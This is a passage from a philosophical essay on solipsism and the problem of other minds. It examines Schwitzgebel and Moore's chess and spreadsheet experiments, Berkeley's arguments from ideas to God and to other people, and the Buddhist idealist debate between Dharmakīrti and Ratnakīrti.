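One objection is that people can dream of losing at chess. Schwitzgebel answers that in such dreams, as he seems to remember them, the moves are vague or make no sense. Someone might dream of proving Fermat's last theorem without dreaming an actual proof. In the experiment, however, he saw particular moves that exploited particular mistakes.

This answer is hard to reconcile with his own rules, because his memories of dreams come from before the day of the experiment. If he can't assume he existed yesterday, he can't assume he has ever dreamed, so he has nothing to compare the chess games with. He has a better reply that doesn't depend on remembering dreams. Even if he was dreaming, something in the dream chose moves he could not have thought of consciously, so the dreamer must have abilities outside conscious experience.

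If the opponent's chess skill is the solipsist's own, it seems to be unconscious. She might reply that it lies at the edge of her consciousness, like the hum of a refrigerator that she has not been attending to. But she can notice the hum by turning her attention to it, and she cannot find out what her opponent is planning that way.

An unconscious part of Anna's mind would explain the results of all three experiments. It could calculate the primes, store the forgotten items and play the winning side at chess, and it could even want her to lose. Schwitzgebel and Moore count this explanation as a defeat for solipsism because they define solipsism as the view that nothing exists beyond the stream of conscious experience. But the explanation defeats only that narrow form of solipsism. Anna could accept every result and still believe that hers is the only mind, provided she thinks her mind includes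 more than her consciousness.

Anna would need a very large unconscious. It would have to contain the skill of everyone who had ever beaten her at anything and every language she overhears but cannot understand, and its plans would have to be hidden from her. She could no longer say that she believes only in what she is directly aware of, and she would have to explain why this hidden thing is part of her rather than something else that affects her. As an idealist who treats skulls as appearances, she could not answer that it is in the same skull. The experiments wouldn't settle this either, because they test only whether something exists beyond her experience.

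### What lies beyond the stream of experience?

Schwitzgebel and Moore allow that the external world could be material, divine, an unconscious part of the author, an evil demon or even an "ectoplasmic computer". Schwitzgebel emphasizes this uncertainty more in his 2024 book, though he had not repeated the experiments. He writes that the experiments establish "almost nothing" about the nature of the external world, except that it can host intelligence and keep its properties for a few hours. He adds that present experience is not a fixed point from which he can confidently recover the rest of the world. Elsewhere in the book, he gives idealism a probability of about 5% and materialism about 55%.

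An idealist who accepts the results can therefore explain them in several ways. God could have produced the moves that seemed to come from Moore. Moore could be a separate finite mind who chose them himself. Or both players could belong to one larger mind that holds more than either is aware of. On any of these explanations, we would expect Schwitzgebel to lose at chess.

The spreadsheet is a particular problem for idealists who believe only in finite minds like ours. Nobody was consciously working out the primes when the labels appeared, so these idealists cannot attribute the calculation to another person's thinking. They could say the computer is the outward appearance of some mental process, or accept a brute law after all. Idealists who believe in God or a larger mind can say the calculation took place in that mind.

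The chess games also do not show that Moore was conscious. Schwitzgebel and Moore acknowledge that a chess program could have won as easily, but say their argument requires only an ability greater than the author's own. The difference between a program and a conscious opponent does matter to someone who wants to know whether there are other subjects. *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism* describes a "lonely being" who lives in a real physical environment but whose friends and neighbours are holograms with no mental lives. This person could lose at chess every day and would be right to believe in an external world but wrong to believe in other minds. The paper argues that it is not obvious how to defend the natural reply that real minds better explain how other people behave, though it leaves open that someone might.

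Even if Moore is conscious, an open individualist can say that the same subject plays both sides, planning the winning attack in one stream of experience and failing to foresee it in the other.

Schwitzgebel tentatively concludes that Moore exists. In a postscript to the book chapter, Moore agrees, but says it isn't clear that he should accept that Schwitzgebel exists. As the stronger player, Moore has not met an intelligence greater than his own, so he can't use the same reasoning, and he suggests they first switch roles for a while.

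## How does Berkeley argue from one mind to many?

If something outside Anna's experience can beat her at chess, she still has to find out what it is. George Berkeley thought an idealist could find out by argument. In *Of the Principles of Humane Knowledge* (first published in 1710), he argues that another mind, God, causes what we see and hear. He then argues that some of the movements and sounds we perceive are signs of other human minds. He defended the same system in *Three Dialogues Between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), in which Philonous speaks for Berkeley and Hylas defends the existence of matter.

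### Ideas and spirits

Berkeley uses "idea" for anything we immediately perceive, so the brown of the oak's bark, its roughness and a pang of grief are all ideas. An apple is a colour, taste, smell, shape and texture that we have found together and given one name, and an oak is the same sort of collection. Berkeley accepts that there are apples and oaks, but denies that there is anything behind the collection that could exist without being perceived.

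Berkeley holds that besides ideas there is something that perceives them, which he calls a mind, spirit, soul or self. It is a subject, because it has experiences, but he adds that it is also active, because it wills and imagines as well as perceives. He argues that ideas are passive and cannot cause anything, because an idea contains only what we perceive in it, and we perceive no power in our ideas when we examine them. Anna sees a bright disc in the sky, feels warm, and concludes that the sun is warming her. According to Berkeley, she has observed only that one idea regularly follows another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* points out that this argument needs the strong premise that ideas have no features we fail to perceive in them. Anyone who thinks that sensations can have hidden features can therefore reject the argument.

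Berkeley holds that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", a claim now known as the likeness principle. He uses it against opponents who said that our ideas are copies of material things. He argues that if we can perceive the supposed originals, they are ideas too, and if we can't, it makes no sense to say that a colour is like something invisible, or that hardness is like something nobody could touch. West (2019), in *Removing Rubbish and Laying Foundations*, argues that Berkeley combines this principle with the assumption that one thing can represent another only by resembling it. Together they imply that an idea can represent only another idea, and therefore cannot give us knowledge of matter.

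This reasoning also seems to prevent us from knowing about minds. Minds are active and ideas are passive, so no idea can resemble or represent a mind. Berkeley accepts that we have no idea of a spirit, and says that blaming our faculties for this is like blaming them for not grasping a round square. But we do understand the word "spirit", and he calls this understanding a "notion". Anna gets her notion of a mind from her own case, since she knows what it is to perceive and to will. She can then use her own mind to think about Ben's, because one mind can resemble another. Berkeley compares this to supposing that the blue Ben sees is like the blue she sees.

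### From involuntary ideas to God

Berkeley's first inference, in sections 25 to 30, goes roughly as follows:

1. My ideas keep changing, so something must cause them.
2. Ideas are passive, so the cause is not another idea.
3. Matter does not exist, so the cause must be a spirit.
4. I can imagine whatever I like, but when I open my eyes in daylight I cannot choose what I will see.
5. So some other spirit causes the ideas of my senses.

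Berkeley thinks step 3 appeals to a familiar kind of cause. Anna knows from imagining a birch that a mind can produce ideas. He says nobody has explained how matter could produce them, and that the materialists admit this.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is less secure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it assumes that a mind causes things only by willing them and is conscious of doing so. That rules out an unconscious part of Anna's own mind as the cause, an explanation that Schwitzgebel's experiments left open. Dreams make the assumption doubtful, because Anna does not choose what happens in them. Henkel notes that Berkeley twice uses dreams to support idealism but does not seem to have considered that they might be a counterexample to this inference. Berkeley could say that another spirit causes dreams too, but he would need a reason to prefer that explanation to one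 that attributes them to an unconscious part of Anna's mind.

Even if step 5 is correct, it does not show that the other spirit is God, or that there is only one such spirit. Berkeley argues for both from the character of our sensory ideas. They are stronger and steadier than the ones we imagine, and they come in regular sequences, which we call laws of nature. He infers from this regularity, and from the beauty of natural things and how well they fit together, that their cause is a single spirit who is eternal, infinitely wise and good. This is a much bigger step than the earlier ones, because several spirits who kept to the same rules could produce the same order, and so could one who was very powerful but not infinite.

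In the *Three Dialogues*, Philonous gives a related argument that makes God a perceiver as well as a cause. He says that the things Anna sees do not depend on her mind, but as ideas they must exist in some mind, so they exist in God's.

### From speech and movement to other people

Anna cannot tell from God's existence whether Ben has a mind. In section 145 of *Of the Principles of Humane Knowledge*, Berkeley says that we know other spirits only through their operations, or the ideas they excite in us. Anna perceives movements and changes, and infers from them that there are "particular agents" like herself who accompany them and help to produce them. She sees the colour, shape and motion of a body and comes to believe that a mind goes with it, but she never sees Ben himself, if "Ben" means the thing that thinks and perceives.

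In *Berkeley on Other Minds*, Cross reconstructs this as an argument with a general rule. Anna perceives ideas of a certain sort. Whenever a mind perceives ideas of that sort, they are effects or signs of some other mind. So there is another mind. The rule has to be about sorts of ideas because the inference depends on a man speaking coherent English, whoever he is and whatever he says.

Berkeley says little in the treatise about which sorts of ideas count as evidence of other minds. West finds a fuller answer in *Alciphron*, a later dialogue, where the title character says that nothing convinces him of another person's existence so much as hearing that person speak. Euphranor, Berkeley's spokesman, agrees that the use of signs is the best evidence of a mind. He then argues that God also speaks to us, through sensible signs that have no necessary connection with what they stand for.

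Scholars disagree about what kind of inference this is. Henkel follows Anita Avramides in reading it as a causal argument: some ideas do not come from my will, so they come from someone else's. West gives more weight to analogy. Anna knows that her own mind moves a body and produces speech, so when she meets a similar body and similar speech, she infers a similar cause. Lorne Falkenstein thinks the likeness between other spirits and oneself is incidental to Berkeley's argument. The disagreement matters because a purely causal argument shows only that some other spirit is responsible for Ben's words, and Anna already believes in one who could be. She seems to need the comparison with herself to infer a mind like her own. Both readings also assume that a second will belongs to a second subject, which an open individualist would deny.

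Berkeley considers the inference to God stronger than the inference to other finite spirits. Philonous admits that we have no demonstrative knowledge that other finite spirits exist, only a probability. Berkeley writes that God's existence is "far more evidently perceived than the Existence of Men". He thinks everything we perceive is a sign of God, while only a small group of ideas indicates any one person.

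### If matter goes, should spirit go too?

Hylas complains that it is unfair for Philonous to believe in spirit while admitting he has no idea of it, yet refuse to believe in matter, of which he also has no idea. To be consistent, Hylas says, Philonous "must either admit matter or reject spirit".

Philonous replies that he rejects matter because its definition is inconsistent, not merely because he lacks an idea of it. The definition requires ideas to exist in something that doesn't perceive and to come from something that doesn't act. There is no such inconsistency in a perceiving thing that has ideas. He also has evidence of spirits, since he knows himself by reflection and sees signs of other people, but he sees no sign of matter.

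Hylas then suggests that Philonous might be only a system of "floating Ideas" with no substance to support them. Philonous answers that he is one self who perceives both colours and sounds, and that he must be distinct from both because a colour cannot perceive a sound. This argument shows that his colours and sounds occur together, but it does not clearly show that some further thing has them, because they could be parts of one stream of experience. Berkeley had considered a view like this in his early notebooks, where he called the mind a "congeries of Perceptions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it disappointing that he never explicitly answered this view. If the view is right, there can still be many minds, but they are streams of experience rather than spirits in Berkeley's sense.

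Cross makes a similar complaint about other people. In section 18 Berkeley argues that we can have any of our ideas without bodies to cause them, as we do in dreams, so our ideas do not show that bodies exist. But Anna can also dream of a conversation when no other mind is causing what she hears. By the same reasoning, hearing Ben speak does not show that he has a mind. Cross concludes that Berkeley's position leads to solipsism about what can be known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid had argued more broadly that Descartes' philosophy, as Berkeley and others developed it, ends in solipsism.

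If Berkeley claims only that other minds are probable, a few dreamed conversations do not refute him, just as a few forged letters do not stop letters from being evidence of writers. But a materialist can defend belief in material bodies the same way, so Berkeley needs to explain why the two cases differ. West finds the explanation in Philonous's remark that we can recognize a statue as Julius Caesar only if we already know something about him. Materialists never perceive matter apart from ideas, so they have no way to learn that any idea is a sign of it. Anna, however, directly knows her own mind and the ideas it causes.

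Melissa Frankel objects that Anna cannot compare Ben's mind with her own. West replies that Anna doesn't have to, because the argument starts from something she knows directly, the relation between her mind and the ideas it causes. This distinguishes minds from matter, since Anna has one example of a mind and the materialist has no example of matter. But one example is weak evidence for a conclusion about everyone else. It does more to explain how Anna can understand the claim that Ben has a mind than to show that the claim is likely to be true.

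### Does God leave other people anything to explain?

According to Henkel, Jonathan Bennett objects that Berkeley's first inference undermines his second. If God causes all of Anna's sensory ideas, God causes her to see Ben's lips move and to hear his voice. She doesn't need Ben's mind to explain either, so she has no reason to believe in it. She would escape solipsism but be alone with God, which Henkel considers hardly more appealing.

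Berkeley invites this objection in section 147. He says that when we affect other people, our wills only move our own limbs. Whether that movement produces an idea in anyone else's mind "depends wholly on the Will of the Creator". So when Ben tells Anna that a branch has fallen, he decides to speak, but God has to make her hear him.

A defender of Berkeley can reply that Ben is still needed. God's general way of acting explains how sounds reach Anna, and Ben's decision explains why she hears these words now. Philonous says that finite spirits use their own wills to direct limited powers that come from God. However, Anna perceives only the words. The God she already believes in could choose them as well as cause her to hear them, so if she wants to believe in no more minds than she needs, she will leave Ben out.

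Falkenstein suggests that Anna can find better evidence in people's faults, because some of the behaviour she observes is greedy, stupid or perverse, and a wise and good God would not behave that way. Philonous makes a related point when Hylas accuses him of making God the author of murder, replying that sin lies in the will and not in the outward movement, and that finite spirits direct their own powers. West accepts Falkenstein's reading and concludes that when Anna witnesses an immoral act that is not her own, she can reasonably infer another imperfect being is present. Following Sukjae Lee, he acknowledges that if Berkeley is read as making God the cause of everything, it is hard to hold people responsible for what they do.

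This is the most promising reply to Bennett, because it points to something that finite minds could explain and God seemingly could not. But it conflicts with what Berkeley says about natural evils. He argues that fruit blighted in the blossom and rain that falls on deserts result from general laws that benefit us, and that we would see particular pains as good if we could see their place in the whole. If God can have good reasons for a blight, God might also have good reasons for showing Anna a cruel neighbour who has no mind. Berkeley can answer that this would be worse than a blight because it would deceive her, but then his case for other people depends on God's honesty.

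### Could God be deceiving us about other people?

Henkel thinks this is how Berkeley answers Bennett. Because nature is regular, we can learn that food nourishes us and fire warms us, and plan how to get pleasure and avoid pain. Berkeley takes this as a sign that the author of nature is benevolent. If so, we have no reason to think that our belief in other minds comes from deception.

Henkel objects that a malevolent God could also have made an orderly world. A torturer who wants to cause as much suffering as possible has to keep the victim alive and lucid. The torturer might also make the victim believe in loved ones, who could then appear to suffer too. The order of our experience therefore shows only that its author wants us to have coherent experience. Henkel concludes that Berkeley seems committed to believing that only he and God exist.

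That conclusion is too strong, because the failure of Berkeley's argument would leave him only agnostic about other people. He could also reply that he did not appeal to order alone. In section 146 he mentions the laws of pain and pleasure and the instincts of animals, which he thinks suit creatures to their lives. Many people are also comfortable much of the time, which is some evidence against Henkel's torturer, a God who wants to cause as much pain as possible, but not much against an indifferent God, who would have no particular reason to be honest with Anna.

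Even a perfectly good God might let her be wrong about Ben. Hylas asks whether God would deceive all mankind by leading them to believe in matter if there were none. Philonous doubts that many people other than a few philosophers believe in matter in the sense he rejects. He also says that we can attribute an opinion to God only if God has revealed it or made it so evident that we cannot help accepting it. God is not responsible for errors that come from prejudice or thoughtlessness, however common they are.

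By this standard, God's goodness guarantees that Ben has a mind only if Anna cannot help believing that he does. Belief in other people may well meet the standard. Schopenhauer thought that anyone who sincerely lacked this belief belonged in a madhouse. But Berkeley would then be relying on our being unable to give the belief up, and the inference from speech and movement would matter much less than section 145 suggests. Henkel prefers the argument of the Buddhist idealist Dharmakīrti, which he thinks avoids Berkeley's difficulty.

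### Do two people ever see the same thing?

Suppose Ben does have a mind. Hylas points out that an idea in one person's mind cannot be in anyone else's. If the oak is made of ideas, it seems to follow that Anna and Ben never see the same oak.

Philonous answers that whether two people can see the same thing depends on what "same" means. In ordinary speech, people call things the same when they notice no difference between them, and in this sense two people can. Philosophers use the word more strictly but disagree on its definition, so the answer may change with the definition. He imagines a house whose outer walls stay up while builders replace all the rooms. One person calls it the same house and another does not, though they agree about everything that has happened to it. Philonous thinks the dispute about perception is also only about the word. He adds that materialists have the same difficulty,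 because they also believe that each of us immediately perceives only our own ideas.

This answer works best when two people's ideas are exactly alike. Anna and Ben see the oak from opposite sides, so their ideas are numerically distinct and also look different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another answer that suits their case better. If an oak is a bundle of ideas, and perceiving one part of the bundle is enough to perceive the oak, then Anna and Ben can see the same oak through different ideas.

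We then need to know why Anna's ideas and Ben's belong to the same bundle. Berkeley says we combine ideas into one thing when we notice that they go together. But Anna never perceives Ben's ideas, so she cannot notice that they go with hers. Hylas says materialists can appeal to an external original that both people's ideas represent. Philonous replies that he can also appeal to an original outside both their minds, provided it exists in the mind of God.

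The original cannot be a view of the oak like Anna's, because Berkeley holds that God has no sensations, and Philonous asks how something we can sense could resemble something we cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a solution in which an unperceived oak exists because God has decided to give suitable ideas to anyone in the right place to see it. Kenneth Winkler adds that God must have an idea of what he is deciding to do. On this interpretation, Anna and Ben share a world because one divine plan determines what each of them perceives, even though they share no sensations.

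The same plan explains why Ben's report of the fallen branch matches what Anna sees. God gives each of them ideas that fit together. But God could give Anna the sound of a matching report even if Ben had no mind, so their agreement gives her no separate evidence that Ben exists. Idealists who do not believe in God need another explanation for why people's ideas fit together.

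## Can an idealist infer other minds without God?

Berkeley relied on God to explain why different people's ideas fit together, but other people then no longer seemed needed to explain anything. More than a thousand years earlier, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti had argued for other minds on idealist principles without appealing to a creator. Kachru (2019), in *Ratnakīrti and the Extent of Inner Space*, calls him the first philosopher in any tradition to recognize explicitly that solipsism threatens our knowledge of others.

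In this argument Dharmakīrti, who wrote in the seventh century, takes the standpoint of Yogācāra, a Buddhist school which holds that what we take for outer objects is consciousness, though he did not take it everywhere. Mahanta, in *Can a Vijñānavādi Consistently Admit the Existence of Other Mind?*, cites Pradeep Gokhale's view that Dharmakīrti was drawn both to idealism and to the realism of another Buddhist school, the Sautrāntika, although the two are incompatible.

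### Minds without a lasting self

In the *Twenty Verses*, an influential Yogācāra text, Vasubandhu (fourth or fifth century) argues from dreams, illusions and eye diseases that we could have all our experiences without physical objects to cause them. He also considers an objection about other minds, which the Chinese commentator Kuiji later spelled out as a dilemma. In the translation given in *Through the Mirror* (Li 2019), the opponent asks how anyone can speak of knowing other minds if we cannot perceive them. If we can perceive them, we perceive something outside our own minds, and the doctrine that there is only consciousness looks false.

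In the second half of this dilemma, Ben's mind is an exception to the doctrine only if the doctrine denies that anything exists outside Anna's consciousness. If it denies that anything exists outside any consciousness, Ben's mind is no exception, because his mind is consciousness. Vasubandhu answers that even people who can read minds know them imperfectly, which assumes that there are other minds to know.

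Buddhists deny that anyone has a lasting self. Henkel explains that where Berkeley speaks of a mind or soul, Buddhists speak of a continuum, a series of momentary states of awareness linked as cause and effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti*, philosophers in this tradition explain memory and habit by traces that each moment passes to the next. This view of persons is close to empty individualism. When Dharmakīrti asks whether Ben has a mind, he is asking whether there is a second series besides Anna's.

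### Blue and the awareness of blue

Dharmakīrti's best-known argument for idealism starts from the principle that if two things are distinct, we can find one without the other. We never find blue without awareness of blue, so the two are not distinct. The same goes for a pot or heat. Henkel takes the conclusion to be that the world consists only of states of awareness.

A realist can object that finding something already involves being aware of it. Even if blue could exist by itself, nobody would ever find it by itself, so our failure to find it that way proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ratnakīrti* distinguishes the claim that an awareness and its object are not different from the further claim that no objects exist outside the mind. The objection is stronger against the further claim, because the blue that appears to Anna might be part of her awareness even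 if something else, which does not appear to her, also exists. This possibility matters when the argument is about Ben.

### The proof of other continua

Dharmakīrti devoted a whole work to other minds, the *Proof of the Existence of Other Streams of Consciousness*. The Sanskrit original has disappeared, but a Tibetan translation survives. Its main argument, applied to Anna, runs as follows:

1. Anna observes purposive actions, such as speaking and walking.
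2. Awareness causes actions of this type.
3. Her own awareness does not cause some of the ones she observes.
4. So another awareness causes them.

Anna's own actions illustrate step 2. She speaks when she intends to and stays silent when she doesn't. Step 3 comes from looking inward. When she hears Ben say that the oak has lost a branch, she finds no intention of her own to say it, and Dharmakīrti thinks she would have noticed one if she'd had it. Mahanta adds that her own movements arise in her body, whereas Ben's appear to her as separate from it.

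Dharmakīrti argues that realists and idealists are in the same position when they infer other minds. He is answering the objection that an idealist has no right to this inference, because Ben's moving lips are only an appearance to Anna. He asks realists whether we learn of someone's mind from the mere existence of an action or from perceiving it. If its existence were enough, everybody would know everybody else's mind. So the realist also starts from how Ben's action appears to her. She believes that a material body lies behind the appearance, but she has access to that body only through the appearance.

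This reply works against a realist who thinks solipsism is a special problem for idealists. It does not show that the inference is sound, since both sides could be making the same mistake.

### Elimination or analogy?

Readers often take Dharmakīrti to be arguing by analogy. On this reading, Anna's speech comes from her awareness and Ben's speech resembles hers, so his probably comes from a similar awareness. Mahanta reads him this way and gives an example in which Yajñadatta sees Devadatta walking, remembers that his own walking follows from a wish to walk, and infers a similar wish in Devadatta.

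Henkel instead calls it an "argument by remainder", or elimination. On his reading, step 2 concerns all purposive actions, whoever performs them. Some awareness must have caused what Anna hears, and once she has ruled out her own, it must have been another.

An objection by the philosopher R. K. Sharma affects the two readings differently. Dharmakīrti admits that one person's will can move something else. If Anna throws a stone, its flight comes from her intention, and if somebody pushes her down the stairs, her fall comes from theirs. Sharma replies that Anna can then no longer say that her own will always accompanies her own movements, so the argument from analogy loses its premise. Henkel thinks this is a good objection to the argument from analogy, but that Dharmakīrti argues by elimination instead. That argument requires only that some awareness lies behind the action, as it does in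 both cases. Henkel likewise holds that when a parrot repeats a sentence, the words are still a sign of the consciousness of the person who first spoke them.

Henkel is probably right about the form of the argument, but step 2 still needs support. If Anna accepts it based on observations of her own speech, she is generalizing from a single mind, which is the usual objection to the analogy. Henkel offers different support. Buddhists hold that everything has a cause, and for an idealist every cause is in consciousness, so the only remaining question is whose consciousness the cause is in.

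That secures step 2 but makes it apply to too much. The fall of the oak's branch must then also have a cause in consciousness. Anna did not intend it, so by the same reasoning some other mind did. Berkeley would have welcomed this result, but Dharmakīrti is trying to do without such a mind. According to Mahanta, the usual Yogācāra explanation is that objects appear to us as they do because of impressions left by past actions in the same continuum. Anna's own continuum would then make the branch appear to fall, without her intending or expecting it.

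But if traces she knows nothing about can produce a falling branch, they might also produce Ben's voice, which puts step 3 in doubt. Dharmakīrti can answer that speech, unlike a falling branch, requires a present intention, and that Anna would be aware of any intention she had. The assumption that she would be aware of it also weakened Berkeley's inference to God, because it leaves out any unconscious part of Anna's own mind.

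Even if the argument succeeds, it tells Anna little about the mind she infers. In Dharmakīrti's theory of knowledge, perception gives us particular things, while inference gives us only their general features. If Anna sees smoke over a hill, she can infer that there is fire but not what the flames look like. Mahanta, citing Masahiro Inami, says that we likewise infer only mind in general from other people's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for someone counting minds, because Anna has inferred at least one awareness besides her own but needs a further reason to think that Ben and a passing stranger each have their own.

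### Dreams

Most of the *Proof* deals with dreamed conversations, which also count against Berkeley's argument. If Anna can wrongly infer that a stranger in her dream has a mind, and waking life is like a dream, as an idealist thinks, then she seems to have no reason to trust the same inference when she is awake.

Dharmakīrti first points out that realists dream too. In Indian logic, an inference from a sign is valid only if the sign never occurs without the thing it indicates. If a dreamed conversation counts as speech without another mind behind it, then neither realists nor idealists can infer other minds from speech, even when awake.

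Dharmakīrti also defends the dreamer's inference. He holds that the best test of a cognition is whether acting on it succeeds, and in the dream Anna can talk to the stranger and get answers. Her inference is therefore valid within the dream, and she would be mistaken only if she looked for the stranger after waking. But with this defence he gives up much of what he wanted to prove, because the solipsist never doubted that Anna can hold a conversation. If "Ben has a mind" means only that conversation with him succeeds, then it could be true even if nobody feels the pain when Ben stubs his toe.

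A more obscure passage may contain a better answer. Dharmakīrti says that another mind can help cause an illusion some time later. Henkel suggests he means that Anna can dream of people only because she has met some. He compares this with evidence that people blind from birth dream without visual images. The stranger in Anna's dream would then be an indirect effect of real strangers. This explains how dreams could be misleading while waking experience is not, but it cannot persuade a solipsist, who denies that Anna has ever met anyone.

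### Two people who see two moons

Dharmakīrti also has to explain why Anna and Ben agree. He imagines two people with the same eye disease who each see two moons in the sky. Their reports match even though there is no second moon, because similar conditions have produced similar experiences in each of them.

Henkel extends this explanation to ordinary perception. Anna and Ben describe the oak similarly because their perceptual capacities and causal histories are similar. A bat in the same field, he says, would probably describe the tree quite differently if it could talk. Someone in Tokyo cannot be seeing what someone in Istanbul sees, because different histories have brought them to different places. On this account, no single mind produces all of Anna's experiences, so she does not face the possibility that only she and God exist.

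A realist will object that there is one real moon. The disease explains why both people see it double, but the realist will say that the moon explains why both see anything there at all. Dreams are a better model of a world without external objects, and dreamers don't agree about what they see. Dharmakīrti can reply that the example is meant only to show that matching reports do not always require a matching object, and it does show this.

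Similar eyes would not explain why Anna and Ben both find a branch missing today. If their histories are similar enough to explain it, that similarity itself needs explaining. Their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the two series never affected each other. Dharmakīrti's proof already assumes that they can affect each other, because Ben's intention has to help cause what Anna hears.

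### Ratnakīrti's refutation

In the eleventh century Ratnakīrti, a scholar at the Buddhist monastery of Vikramaśīla, wrote a short *Refutation of Other Mental Continua*. Although he usually revered Dharmakīrti, here he introduces Dharmakīrti's position merely as what "some people argue", which Mahanta notes with disapproval. Ratnakīrti objects that Dharmakīrti's idealism rules out the other minds that Dharmakīrti wanted to prove.

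Henkel presents the main idea as a new use of the argument about blue. Anna never finds Ben's anger apart from her awareness of it. By the same reasoning, the anger and the awareness are not distinct, so when she says that Ben is angry, she is describing her own state.

Ratnakīrti had prepared for this in another work, *A Theory of Multifaceted Non-Dual Appearance*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He argues that whatever appears in awareness forms a single whole. When Anna sees green leaves, hears the wind and feels cold, these appear together. If her awareness consisted of atoms of awareness, each aware only of itself, they would be like people in a dark room who cannot see one another, and nobody would see the tree. He concludes that her awareness has no parts and that everything that appears in it is identical with it. He also accepts the Yogācāra doctrine that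 nothing exists outside awareness.

The unity argument alone does not rule Ben out. The pain in Ben's toe does not appear together with Anna's green leaves, so the argument gives no reason to count it as part of the same whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility of several such wholes, completely isolated from one another, and interprets the *Refutation* as Ratnakīrti's attempt to exclude it.

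The argument about blue does not exclude it either, unless "awareness" changes meaning. What appears to Anna when she thinks of Ben's anger is her own thought, and an idealist can agree that this thought is part of her awareness. But this makes his anger nothing more than her thought only if nothing exists beyond what appears to her. Dharmakīrti needs the claim that everything is awareness of some kind, while Ratnakīrti needs the much stronger claim that everything is *this* awareness.

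He has further arguments, which Mahanta sets out. One concerns the will behind Ben's speech. If Anna could perceive this will, she should perceive it, but she does not. If she cannot perceive it, she could never have observed that it causes speech. We learn in the kitchen that visible fire causes smoke, but we learn nothing there about the fire that, in traditional Indian physiology, digests our food. Similarly, Anna has observed only that her own will causes her own speech.

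Dharmakīrti's defenders reply that Ben's will is perceptible, because Ben perceives it. Ratnakīrti answers that a goblin would then also count as perceptible to us, since people say that a yogi can see one. This is a fair objection to Anna's evidence, because Ben's access to his will doesn't give her access to it. But the objection doesn't prove that Ben's will doesn't exist, and a rule against inferring causes we cannot perceive would rule out much of science.

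Ratnakīrti uses our awareness of difference to argue that other minds do not exist. When Anna sees something blue, she sees it as different from red. If her mind were different from Ben's, she should be aware of that difference too, but she is not. She therefore has no more reason to believe in a second mind than in a rabbit's horn, the standard Indian example of something that does not exist.

We would expect Anna to notice a difference between two minds only if she were aware of both. Ratnakīrti could reply that a person is aware of everything about her own awareness, so Anna would notice if hers differed from another. But this fits badly with his own account of difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a thing's differences from other things are relational. If one of those other things had never existed, the thing would lack that difference but would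 itself be the same. Anna's awareness could therefore be exactly as it is now whether or not Ben has one.

### Everyday and ultimate truth

Buddhist philosophers distinguish everyday truth, which we rely on to get things done, from ultimate truth about what exists. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates, Ratnakīrti says he does not mean that "there is no doubt in any way at all" about other continua. He is describing an awareness that accords with reality. In everyday life Anna will go on believing in Ben, just as she does in the oak, and both beliefs help her act successfully. Ratnakīrti thinks both rest on a fundamental mistake, and that liberation consists in ending it.

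The single awareness therefore cannot be Anna's or Ratnakīrti's own. A person is distinct from other persons, and the division into persons is part of the mistake. Most solipsists deny only that other minds exist, but Ratnakīrti also denies that the solipsist exists as a separate person. His view also differs from Advaita Vedānta, a Hindu philosophy that recognizes one eternal consciousness, because he holds that whatever exists lasts only for a moment.

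If nothing exists beyond the present awareness, earlier and later moments do not exist either, and Ratnakīrti's view becomes solipsism of the present moment. Yet he describes the path to liberation as a long series of moments in which awareness gradually becomes clearer, and he defines existence as the ability to produce an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he probably did regard the single awareness as part of a chain of causes. If so, he accepts moments of awareness that do not appear in the present one, and he needs a reason to accept those but reject Ben's. He cannot reply that only the former belong to the same series as the present moment, because whether there is another series is the point in dispute.

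Mahanta suggests that the distinction between the two truths reconciles the two philosophers, because Dharmakīrti proves other minds at the everyday level and Ratnakīrti denies them at the ultimate level. This may be historically accurate, but idealism is a theory of what ultimately exists, so on that reading Dharmakīrti has not shown an idealist that there is more than one mind.

### What was Ratnakīrti's objection?

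Scholars describe the disagreement between Dharmakīrti and Ratnakīrti in different ways. Perrett (2017), in *Buddhist idealism and the problem of other minds*, concludes that the two were working on different problems. Dharmakīrti asks how Anna can know that Ben has a mind, while Ratnakīrti asks how she can even form the idea of a mind that isn't hers. Kachru reads Ratnakīrti as tracing the threat of solipsism to our having two conceptions of mind that cannot be measured against each other, one of which is entirely first-personal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler interpretation, in which Ratnakīrti believes he has proved that reality is one undivided awareness, from which it follows that there are no other minds.

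Ratnakīrti's own words favour this last interpretation, since he says that his refutation is similar to his proof of non-duality. Most other idealists do not accept his doctrine of undivided awareness, so they can reject a conclusion drawn from it. But the part of his case that Perrett and Kachru identify should still worry them, because they have to explain what Anna means by "Ben's pain" if pain, as she knows it, is always something present to her.

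Henkel finds this an "exceedingly difficult challenge" and offers two replies. The first is to give up the argument about blue and rely on other arguments for idealism, such as Vasubandhu's. An idealist who claims only that experience can occur without matter is not committed to identifying Ben's anger with Anna's thought of it. The second reply, which Henkel prefers, is that talk of other minds means at least that some of Anna's states have causes outside her. This gives her statement some content, but not enough, because an unconscious God or a lump of matter would also be a cause outside her, and she meant that something feels pain. Henkel warns that this reply comes close to Berkeley's inference to a different sort of mind.

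Anna can answer Ratnakīrti more directly. She understands the word "pain" because she has learned from her own case what pain is like, and nothing about what it is like limits it to one stream of experience. She already uses the word for yesterday's headache, which is not present to her now. Ratnakīrti would have to show that "painful but not present to me" is a contradiction, like "blue but not coloured". The argument about blue does not show this, because it concerns only things that appear to her.

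Yogācāra philosophers in China had tried to keep both other minds and the doctrine of consciousness-only. Kuiji reports that the Indian master Sthiramati treated the division between self and other as false imagination, so Anna perceives only an image resembling Ben's mind. Li objects that if she imagines how Cindy sees a cat, she experiences the cat but none of Cindy's mind. The translator and philosopher Xuanzang, a contemporary of Dharmakīrti, held instead that other minds are real but depend on ours to appear to us. He compared our experience of them to the world appearing in a mirror.

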